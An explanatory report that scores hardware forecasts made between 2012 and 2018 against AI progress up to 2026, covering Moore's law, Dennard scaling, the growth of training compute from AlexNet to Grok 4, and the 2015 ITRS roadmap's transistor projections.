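# How well hardware forecasts of 2012 to 2018 anticipated AI progress

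## What the forecasts claimed and how they can be scored

Between 2012 and 2018, engineers, companies and independent researchers published forecasts about computer hardware and its consequences for artificial intelligence (AI). Many expected ordinary silicon chips to stop improving within a few years, and some concluded that AI progress would slow as a result. Others expected a new kind of machine to take over, one that imitated the brain or calculated with light or quantum states. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts against events up to December 2026. Several use terms that sound simpler than they are, so checking them fairly requires some background on how chips improve.

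### Transistors, process nodes and Moore's law

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, which are switches with no moving parts. Current flows between two terminals of a transistor, and the voltage on a third terminal between them, the gate, turns that current on or off. The gate length is the physical length of the gate, and for decades a shorter gate meant a faster switch.

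Chip makers improve their manufacturing in generations, or process nodes, which they name in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 22 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. Each new node traditionally made the features on a chip about 30 percent smaller, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The node name used to match the gate length, but it no longer matches any measured length. *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), an article by Samuel K. Moore in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives two examples: transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, while those that Intel introduced at the 22 nm node in 2011 had 26 nm gates. A forecast that transistors will stop shrinking can therefore come true even if node names keep falling.

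Moore's law began with Gordon Moore's *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), which forecast that a single chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page in its history of the chip industry, Moore had drawn a line through just five data points, which implied a doubling every year. The law is now usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the rate Moore adopted in 1975. It is an observation about the chip industry, which then planned its work to keep the observation true.

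The score depends a good deal on the doubling period. Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies the transistor count by 32, while doubling every 18 months, a version engineers also use, multiplies it by about 100. Anyone who picks the period after the fact can make the same chips look on schedule or far behind. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, compared Intel's processors with the two-year version and found them about 15-fold behind by 2018.

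### Dennard scaling and the turn to many cores

Until the mid-2000s smaller transistors brought a second benefit, and for most computer users it was the more important one. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together, the power that a chip uses per unit of area stays constant. This is Dennard scaling. An appendix to the US National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out the arithmetic:

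$$\text{power per area} = \text{(transistors per area)} \times \text{(capacitance)} \times \text{(clock rate)} \times \text{(voltage)}^2$$

Capacitance is the charge needed per volt each time a transistor switches, and the clock rate is the number of steps the chip performs each second. When a chip's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of κ, typically 1.4 per generation, the number of transistors per unit area rises by κ², capacitance falls by κ, the clock rate can rise by κ, and the square of the voltage falls by κ². These changes cancel exactly, so each generation could fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40 percent faster while producing the same heat.

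Designers could not keep lowering the voltage, because at very low voltages a transistor no longer switches off cleanly and current leaks through it. If the voltage stays constant, then by the formula power per area rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with every generation. If the clock rate also stays constant, power per area still rises by a factor of κ, which is an increase of 40 percent. An ordinary computer can remove at most a few hundred watts of heat per chip, so power per area could not keep rising for long.

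"Around 2005" is a fair shorthand for when Dennard scaling failed, but estimates differ. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dates the failure to 2004, when growth in clock rates fell from about 100-fold per decade to about 2-fold. Hennessy and Patterson, who looked at power per area, found that the scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012.

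Manufacturers still got more transistors with each generation, but could no longer run them much faster. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. That is a form of parallelism: doing many calculations at once, within one chip or across many. The catch is an old result called Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a program has to run step by step, then *n* cores speed the whole program up by

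$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If the sequential share *s* is 1 percent, 64 cores give a speedup of about 39, though Hennessy and Patterson put it at about 35. The speedup cannot exceed 100 with any number of cores. Most ordinary programs have a sequential share well above 1 percent.

### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds up the results to get $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Writing the weights of all the units in a layer as the rows of a table turns the layer's calculation into one matrix multiplication. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) shows in a small worked example that each entry of the result is independent of the others, so a computer can calculate them all at the same time.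 Training adjusts the weights over many examples. The computer works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, which is also mostly matrix multiplication.

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) analyzed the training of BERT, a language model from Google. In one of its layers, matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. Much of the remaining time went on moving numbers to and from memory. So neural networks suit parallel chips very well, but a chip's advertised arithmetic speed overstates the speed it reaches in training.

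Graphics processors (GPUs), developed to draw images, already did many identical calculations at once. A GPU is an accelerator, a chip specialized for one kind of work. Google later built a more specialized one, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google's paper *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes the first version, whose core is a grid of 256 × 256 small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. This version only ran networks that other chips had trained. Hennessy and Patterson report that on six common jobs of that kind, it was 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power.

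The basic unit in this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second, and price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Progress depends on methods as well as hardware, because a better method can reach the same result with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

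### The situation in 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. They had trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards (GPUs). They thought the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it. Their expectation that faster GPUs and larger datasets would improve the results was also a forecast, and a good one. The win led many researchers to take up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

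Chip engineers were more pessimistic. In its 2011 volume, subtitled "Game Over or Next Level?", the National Research Council committee wrote that it knew of no alternative to parallel systems and no good general method of programming them. It expected power to limit even parallel machines within a decade, and thought that transistor density would probably fall behind its usual pace within 10 to 15 years. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, doubted that many programs had enough parallelism to use a chip with 100 cores.

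These engineers had considered parallelism but doubted that most software could use it. Their doubt was reasonable, because decades of existing programs ran step by step and were hard to rewrite. Training a neural network was unusual because it needed a lot of computation, much of which could run in parallel. In 2012 it was also a small part of computing, and few chip designers had reason to plan around it. The training compute of the largest models has since grown by many orders of magnitude.

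### Eight forecasts to score

The forecasts, or groups of forecasts, are these:

1. The last edition of the chip industry's joint roadmap, dated 2015, put the end of conventional transistor shrinking at 2021, although its writers insisted, as the trade news site HPCwire reported, that Moore's law would continue.
2. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast in 2011, and took up the argument again in 2013 in *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, that power limits would force designers to keep a growing part of every chip switched off ("dark silicon").
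3. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimated in 2015 that supercomputers would not match the brain before 2037.
4. Several writers argued in 2017 and 2018 that the cost of ever larger training runs would stop the growth of AI computing.
5. Forecasters of the period also held views, often unstated, on how much better algorithms would add to progress in hardware.
6. IBM developed TrueNorth, a chip whose circuits imitate neurons, and expected a future for brain-like hardware in AI.
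7. Developers of optical computers, which calculate with light, promised exascale machines (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) by 2020.
8. Some advocates of quantum computing forecast that it would replace ordinary machine learning.

### How to score them

The first step in scoring a forecast is to separate its hardware claim (what will happen to a technology, and by when) from its AI claim (what follows for AI). The AI claim usually depends on the hardware claim plus an assumption, such as "if chips stall, AI stalls", which can be wrong even when the hardware claim is right.

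Some forecasters made no claim about AI. Their entry is "none", even if readers inferred a claim from the text. The roadmap complained about this kind of reading, saying that casual observers had taken the end of one scaling method for the end of Moore's law.

Each claim then gets one of five grades. It is *right* if what the forecaster predicted happened by the given date and at roughly the given size. It is *partly right* if the direction was correct but the date or size was clearly off, or if one part of a compound claim failed. It is *wrong* if events went the other way. It is *not yet due* if its date is after December 2026, though the forecaster's intermediate steps may be checkable long before then. It is *too vague to grade* if no event could have counted against it.

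Suppose an engineer wrote in 2012, "By 2018 general-purpose processors will gain only a few percent in speed each year, so neural networks will stop getting better at recognizing pictures." The hardware claim is right, since Hennessy and Patterson put the yearly gain by then at about 3 percent. The AI claim is wrong, because training on GPUs kept the networks improving. The two claims therefore need separate grades. Small changes in wording also change the result. If the engineer had written "no gain at all" instead of "only a few percent", the hardware claim would be only partly right. With "by 2035" in place of "by 2018", it would not yet be due, and with "sooner or later" it would be too vague to grade. If the sentence ended at "each year", there would be no AI claim to grade.

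The biggest limitation of this exercise is the choice of cases. Anyone picking forecasts in 2026 knows how things turned out, and people remember bold failures better than dull successes. Many engineers in 2014 must have correctly expected GPUs to keep getting faster for a few more years, but people rarely mention those forecasts. The proportion of these eight forecasts graded as wrong is therefore not an estimate of how good hardware forecasters were in general, though the cases can show how particular forecasts failed.

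The cases are also not independent of one another. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues took one of their two sets of transistor projections from the 2010 edition of the industry roadmap, so an error there would carry over into their results. The cases also differ in purpose, so a missed forecast means something different in each. An industry roadmap is meant to coordinate suppliers, while a young company sets a delivery date partly to attract investors.

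Finally, a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would advance quickly because clock rates would soon start climbing again would have been right about AI but wrong about the cause. Scoring the hardware and AI claims separately catches this mistake. It does not catch two errors that cancel to produce a correct date, so finding those requires checking the forecaster's reasoning step by step.

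## How much computing power AI gained between 2012 and 2026

Most of the AI claims in these forecasts depend on an expectation about how much computing power developers would be able to use to train neural networks. In 2012 AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, roughly a billion times as much. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

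### The growth of training compute

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee (the game of Go) | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 45 million |
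| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 billion |

AlexNet is a fair starting point because it was large for its time but not the largest. Another image-recognition system from July 2012 used slightly more computation, 6.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

Training compute grew a billionfold in a little under 13 years. That is 30 doublings, or one about every five months. The pace was uneven, with 12 doublings in the 40 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Lee and only seven in the next 52 months, up to GPT-3.

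A growth rate based on two models depends heavily on which two, so Epoch AI also fits trend lines through many. Across 428 notable models published since 2010, it estimates that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though the headline on the same page gives 4.4. Epoch AI's newest figures, in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), cover only the most compute-intensive language models. Their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in all.

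Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months in the decades before deep learning, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months after about 2010. The researchers found no sudden jump between the two periods, and their results barely changed whether they started the new era in 2010 or in 2012.

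The old pace probably matched Moore's law because researchers trained their systems on whatever computers they had. In 2010, half a century of data would have supported using Moore's law to forecast the computing power behind AI. If the old pace had continued after AlexNet, the largest model of mid-2025 would have used between 40 and 500 times AlexNet's compute.

### How researchers estimate training compute

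Few companies publish the training compute of their models, so most of these numbers are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, describes several methods. One works from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{time} \times \text{share of peak speed}$$

The last term accounts for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory and, in a large cluster, for one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of peak performance.

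Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when it knows enough about the model, because then it does not have to guess that share. Its worked example is the Transformer, the 2017 Google network on which later language models build. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forwards through the network takes about 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP. Working backwards through the layers takes about twice as much again, so the total per token is three times the forward figure. Google used 25,000 tokens in each training step and ran 300,000 steps:

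$$3.1 \times 10^{8} \times 3 \times 25{,}000 \times 300{,}000 \approx 7 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

When a company discloses neither the hardware nor the size of a model, researchers can still estimate its training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This method is rough, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known training compute.

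### AlexNet and Grok 4, factor by factor

The hardware formula also makes it possible to split the billionfold gain into parts. AlexNet's two graphics cards were Nvidia GTX 580s, each with a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s by Nvidia's specification. Over 5.5 days of training, or 475,200 seconds, the most the two cards could have done is

$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 475{,}200 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

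Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> is 31 percent of that, which is a believable share of peak speed.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour's use of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2022. The estimate does not settle how many chips ran for how long. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put xAI's first cluster in Memphis at roughly 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, plus about 30,000 newer chips. If xAI used 100,000 chips, the run took about 102 days, and if it used 200,000, it took 51. With 100,000 chips and a peak speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each, the ceiling is

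$$100{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 8.86 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 8.8 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

and the estimate of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> is 57 percent of it. That is above the usual range, so at least one of the inputs is probably somewhat off. At 40 percent of peak, the same chip-hours would yield only 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Factor | AlexNet | Grok 4 | Gain | Doublings |
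|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 100,000 | 50,000-fold | 15.6 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 630-fold | 9.3 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 102 days | 19-fold | 4.2 |
| Share of peak speed | 31% | 57% | 1.8-fold | 0.9 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 billion-fold | 30 |

Doublings are a convenient unit here because gains from different sources multiply, so their doublings can be added. More than half of the 30 doublings came from using more chips, which took a lot of money, as well as software that could divide one training run among thousands of machines. Faster chips account for 9.3 doublings, mostly because designers specialized them for neural network arithmetic.

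Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the most compute-intensive models since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Measured in doublings, more chips account for about 41 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. Longer runs account for a larger share in this period than in the comparison with AlexNet, probably because the move from a desktop computer to a data centre had already happened by 2018. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor.

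### What transistor doubling alone would have given

If the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years from AlexNet to Grok 4, and computing speed had risen in proportion, speed would have increased 84-fold over 6.4 doublings. Over a full 14 years, to late 2026, the gain would be 128-fold over 7 doublings. Under the faster version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, the gain by the date of Grok 4 would be about 370-fold.

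A forecaster who predicted transistor counts perfectly in 2012 and used them to estimate the computing power behind AI would have been too low by a factor of about 13 million. A transistor forecast could have covered at most about a fifth of the doublings in that computing power. Even in the row for chip speed, it would have left about three of the 9.3 doublings unexplained.

Some forecasters thought that transistors would stop improving. If that had happened in 2012 and the other factors had grown as much as they did, training compute would have lost 6.4 doublings but still grown about 13-million-fold. The other factors might well not have grown as much, though, because the factors depend on one another.

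The factors behind the gain depended on each other, most clearly chip speed and the number of chips. Doing Grok 4's training in the same 102 days on cards as slow as AlexNet's, at the same share of peak speed, would have taken about 63 million of them. Nobody would have built that machine, so faster chips contributed 9.3 doublings of their own and also made the other doublings practical. But if chips had improved more slowly, developers might have spent more on them or worked harder on efficient methods. The table divides the gain arithmetically among the factors, but it doesn't show how much smaller the gain would have been without one of them.

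More chips running for proportionally less time would also give the same total. If xAI used 200,000 chips for 51 days, the first row of the table would rise to 16.6 doublings and the third would fall to 3.2. The share of peak speed that chips reach tends to drop as a cluster grows, because more chips have to exchange results. It also drops when arithmetic speeds up faster than memory does.

How long a training run is worth continuing depends on how fast methods and chips improve. A developer who starts a very long run is committed to today's methods and, to a large extent, today's chips, while a rival who waits can start with better ones and finish sooner. For this reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, and that on current trends the leading language models will reach that length around 2027. A run of 102 days could double in length little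 more than once before reaching that limit.

Chip supply constrains the largest factor in a similar way. According to *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new chips would have to double every year, which could not go on for many years.

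### How uncertain the estimates are

The figure for AlexNet is reliable because its developers published the hardware, training time and network design. Recent figures are much less reliable. Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database one of three confidence levels, with margins of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It says its numbers for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. For example, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning (training by reward for reaching a goal) for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That multiple is useful only if the figure for Grok 3 is known, and Epoch AI lists 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for that model in one place and 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in another. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ more than threefold.

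If the figure for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of ten, the gain since AlexNet would be 100 million-fold or 10 billion-fold instead of a billion-fold. That is a difference of 3.3 doublings out of 30, and either gain would still be far larger than the 84-fold gain from transistors.

The FLOP counts also mix two levels of precision. AlexNet's cards used 32-bit numbers, while the H100's speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is for less precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally. In 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, only some 42 times as fast as a GTX 580. Counting the operations equally is reasonable for measuring how much training a chip can do, because neural networks lose little from the lower precision. It would be misleading for, say, a forecast about scientific simulations, where precision matters more.

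It is also unclear where training begins and ends. Epoch AI's figures leave out the experiments that companies run before the final training run, although these can use more computing power than the final run. The largest run also does not always produce the best model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding. OpenAI had learned to get more from post-training, the stage that follows the main run on large amounts of text. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

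Estimates for 2026 are sparse. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, pointed out that half of the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*. That would be about two billion times the compute used for AlexNet, but only twice that used for Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier. A fivefold yearly trend would have produced at least a fivefold increase over that period. Either the largest runs have started to grow more slowly or some company has trained a bigger model without saying so.

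Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training, according to a company statement relayed in a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. But the statement covers some models that advanced the state of the art, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's figure and about 200 million times AlexNet's. The billionfold gain therefore describes the largest training runs. For a typical leading model of 2026, the gain in computing power may be several times smaller, and better methods made up the difference.

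## The 2015 chip industry roadmap: transistors would stop shrinking by 2021

Transistor doubling could account for at most about a fifth of the growth in AI's computing power, but chip makers had planned it in great detail. Their plan was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which engineers from chip makers, equipment suppliers and universities rewrote every two years. The industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sponsored it. The roadmap's tables listed the dimensions and materials a leading chip would need over the next 15 years. A company that built printing machines for chip factories could look up what its customers would want in 2020 and start designing for it.

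A shared roadmap only made sense while many companies competed at the leading edge. Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors* counted 19 makers of cutting-edge logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) in 2001 and four in 2016. Each of those four had its own secret roadmap and, as the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest put it, little motivation to compare directions with its rivals. The 2015 edition of the shared roadmap, published in July 2016, was the last.

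### What the last edition forecast

The forecast that made headlines comes from the chapter on conventional chip scaling, ITRS's *More Moore* (2015). These are the main rows of its table for logic chips, with lengths in nanometres:

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node name | 16/14 | 11/10 | 8/7 | 6/5 | 4/3 | 2/1.5 |
| Gate length | 24 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
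| Gate pitch | 70 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Wire pitch | 56 | 36 | 24 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Transistor type | FinFET | FinFET | FinFET or gate-all-around | FinFET or gate-all-around | vertical, stacked | vertical, stacked |

Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and wire pitch is the distance from one wire to the next among the chip's finest wires. In a FinFET, the channel, which is the current's path through the silicon, is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel. In a vertical transistor, the current runs up and down.

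In the table, gate length stops shrinking at 10 nm in 2021. The spacing shrinks for one more step, after which the engineers planned to add transistors by stacking them in layers. Saying that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021 is therefore a loose summary of the table, and it would be wrong to conclude that chips would stop improving then.

The previous edition had forecast that gates would keep shrinking until at least 2028. The chapter gives physical and geometric reasons for the change as well as cost, the only reason Digital News Asia gave. A gate can switch off a current only if it controls the whole channel. Below about 10 nm, electrons start to tunnel from one end of the channel to the other, and the transistor leaks. Designers can stop the leak by raising the transistor's turn-on voltage, but then less current flows when it is on and it switches more slowly. Lowering the supply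 voltage to save power slows it further. A conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for every tenfold cut in current, so a hundred-thousand-fold cut takes at least 0.3 volts, about half of a 0.6-volt supply. The engineers also expected that by 2020 fins could get no thinner and contacts no narrower, which would leave no room to shorten the gate.

(The chapter is not quite consistent. One passage still has gates falling below 10 nm between 2023 and 2030, perhaps a leftover from the earlier edition.)

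### Gate length

Production gates never reached 10 nm. The table was already optimistic in its first column, which listed 24 nm. A 2016 post on the trade site SemiWiki put the gates in 14 nm and 16 nm phone chips at about 34 nm. *More Moore* (2020), from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which replaced the ITRS, projected that gate length would settle at about 12 nm, but not until around the end of the 2020s.

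At IEDM 2024, the main yearly conference on transistor research, Intel (2024) showed gate-all-around transistors with 6 nm gates, about half as long as the successor's limit. According to Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM*, the transistors were 45 nm apart, no closer together than in products. This supports the roadmap's economic argument, since a chip maker gains little from shortening a gate when other parts set the spacing.

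The roadmap was partly right about gate length. Shrinking the gate did become nearly useless as a way to improve chips, as the roadmap predicted, but gate length stalled at a higher value than predicted, and the roadmap expected the last few nanometres of shrinkage far too early.

### Gate-all-around and stacked transistors

The table listed gate-all-around transistors as an option from 2019, the date HPCwire reported, but according to the accompanying text the industry would need them after 2020. Samsung began making 3 nm chips with them in June 2022. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, kept FinFETs at 3 nm and switched at its 2 nm node, N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. Intel switched at about the same time with its 18A node.

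The engineers correctly predicted that gate-all-around transistors would succeed fin-based ones, and their reason was broadly right. The trade journalist Dave Lammers reported an explanation from Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys. Manufacturers print and etch fins, whose width varies with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm. Because a fin thinner than about 3.5 nm may collapse, designers must aim for at least about 5.5 nm, which leaves a margin of a little over three standard deviations. Manufacturers grow the channel of a gate-all-around transistor as a layer, whose thickness varies by less than 0.2 nm.

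The date was three to six years early, depending on the company, so this claim is also *partly right*. The 2020 successor, written closer to the events, was more accurate. It forecast that FinFETs would last until 2025 and that gate-all-around transistors would start after 2022, which is almost exactly what happened.

The roadmap's forecast of vertical and stacked transistors in 2024 was wrong. That year, TSMC researchers described a working inverter made of one transistor stacked on another, but Semiconductor Digest covered it as conference research. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, Samavedam's presentation from the Belgian research institute imec, places stacking at the "A7" (0.7 nm) node and beyond, in the early 2030s.

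One difficulty with stacking transistors is defects, because every extra layer adds critical printing steps and a chip fails if any of them goes wrong. According to IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), stacking would require defects per printing step to fall roughly tenfold with each node, many times faster than they have been falling. Flash memory makers began stacking on schedule and had 96 layers in volume production by 2020, but flash features are relatively large and easier to print.

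### Spacing and transistor density

The roadmap was too optimistic about how many transistors would fit on a chip, which is what matters for AI. TSMC's 3 nm chips have a gate pitch of 45 to 48 nm and a wire pitch of about 23 nm. The roadmap's table listed 24 nm and 12 nm for that node, about half the actual values.

The reason is visible in a sum. A 2024 analysis on SemiWiki breaks the gate pitch down like this:

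$$\text{gate pitch} = \text{gate length} + \text{contact width} + 2 \times \text{spacer thickness}$$

The contact is the metal plug that connects the transistor to its wires, and a spacer insulates it from the gate on each side. In 2020 the successor roadmap put the minimum gate pitch at 38 nm, with a 12 nm gate and a contact of about 14 nm, which leaves 6 nm for each spacer. The older target of a 24 nm pitch with a 10 nm gate would leave only 14 nm, so a contact of the same size would leave no room for spacers.

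ITRS relied on vertical transistors to reach the 24 nm spacing, because their gate length runs vertically and does not add to the spacing. The industry missed that target because vertical transistors did not arrive.

Apple's phone chips make a convenient measure of density, since the company gives their transistor counts and outside analysts measure their areas:

| Chip | Year | Node | Transistors | Area | Million per mm² |
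|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A12 | 2018 | 7 nm | 6.9 billion | 83 mm² | 83 |
| A14 | 2020 | 5 nm | 11.8 billion | 88 mm² | 134 |
| A17 Pro | 2023 | 3 nm | 19 billion | 104 mm² | 183 |

Transistor density in phone chips rose 2.2-fold in five years, doubling about every 4.4 years. Moore's law, at two years per doubling, would have given a 5.7-fold increase. Phone chips combine logic, memory and other circuits, so these figures understate the increase for logic alone.

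TSMC gives a further gain of about 15 percent for N2 over an improved version of its 3 nm node, N3E. The roadmap's own targets for every node, each lasting two to three years, make a harsh comparison:

| | ITRS target per node | TSMC, N3E to N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the same energy | over 30% higher | 14–15% higher |
| Energy per switch | over 50% lower | 24–35% lower |
| Area | over 50% smaller | about 13% smaller |

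The speed and energy figures for N2 come from Lapedus and vary with voltage, so they are only roughly comparable with the target column. N2 reached about half the target for speed, somewhat more than half for energy, and about a quarter for area.

Transistors got denser, but far more slowly than the engineers planned, so the roadmap's own density claim is partly right. The popular claim that they would stop getting denser in 2021 was wrong.

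### How density rose while gates barely shrank

Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one simple operation. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, and its height is the number of wire tracks times the wire pitch. Density can therefore rise in several ways without a shorter gate.

TSMC's 7 nm node had a gate pitch of about 57 nm and cells 240 nm tall, or six tracks of 40 nm. For the A14 (1.4 nm) generation, which imec expects in 2028, Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 45 nm and a cell height of 115 nm, or 5.5 tracks of about 21 nm. The gain in density is

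$$\frac{57 \times 240}{45 \times 115} \approx 2.6$$

Over ten years, closer gates contribute a factor of 1.27, closer wires about 1.9, and fewer tracks about 1.1, so most of the gain comes from the wires.

(The 21 nm wire pitch also clears up a common confusion. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* gives 23 nm as the distance between gates at the 3 nm node and 21 nm at 14A. Those are wire pitches. The gates are about twice as far apart.)

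Cutting tracks means fitting each cell's transistors and their connections into less height. Engineers made fins taller so that each one carries more current, then used fewer fins per transistor. They moved the gate's contacts from one side to directly on top of its active part, and they narrowed the gaps between neighbouring cells. The industry calls this design-technology co-optimization, which means changing the circuit layout and the manufacturing process together. SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions* summarizes a 2024 talk in which Ann Kelleher of Intel described it as the stage that followed simple shrinking.

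Intel's 18A also saves space by bringing power in from the back of the silicon. The thick power lines used to take up room on the front, alongside the signal wires, and moving them lets cells shrink without finer wires or shorter gates. The 2015 chapter listed new structures and wiring problems among its challenges, but its targets relied on finer spacing much more than the eventual chips did.

### Memory cells

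SRAM is the fast memory on the same chip as the circuits that do the arithmetic. It stores each bit in six transistors, and AI accelerators need a lot of it to keep numbers close to those circuits.

TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. It was still 0.021 in N3E, so that node gave no extra memory per area even though it packed logic much more tightly. The 2 nm generation improved SRAM density only a little, by not quite 20 percent, with TSMC and Intel both at about 38 megabits per square millimetre. SemiWiki's 2024 analysis concluded that SRAM cells had virtually stopped shrinking.

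Small differences between transistors affect memory cells more than logic. The transistors in a cell hold one another in balance, so if one is slightly weaker than its neighbour, the cell can lose its bit when read. These random differences grow as transistors shrink. ITRS correctly warned of this problem in 2015 and even called for a revolutionary replacement for the six-transistor cell, but its general target of halving area at every node made no allowance for it and was wrong.

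### Cost per transistor

Cost was supposed to be the reason that shrinking would end. ITRS wanted each node to raise the cost of a wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers print many chips at once, by less than 25 percent. If the area of a chip halves, the chip then costs

$$0.5 \times 1.25 \approx 0.63$$

of what it did before, which matches the 35 to 40 percent saving in the roadmap. With the density gain that Apple got between its 5 nm and 3 nm chips, 1.37-fold, the same increase in wafer cost would make each transistor only about 9 percent cheaper (1.25 / 1.37 ≈ 0.91). With the 15 percent of N2, each transistor would cost about 9 percent more.

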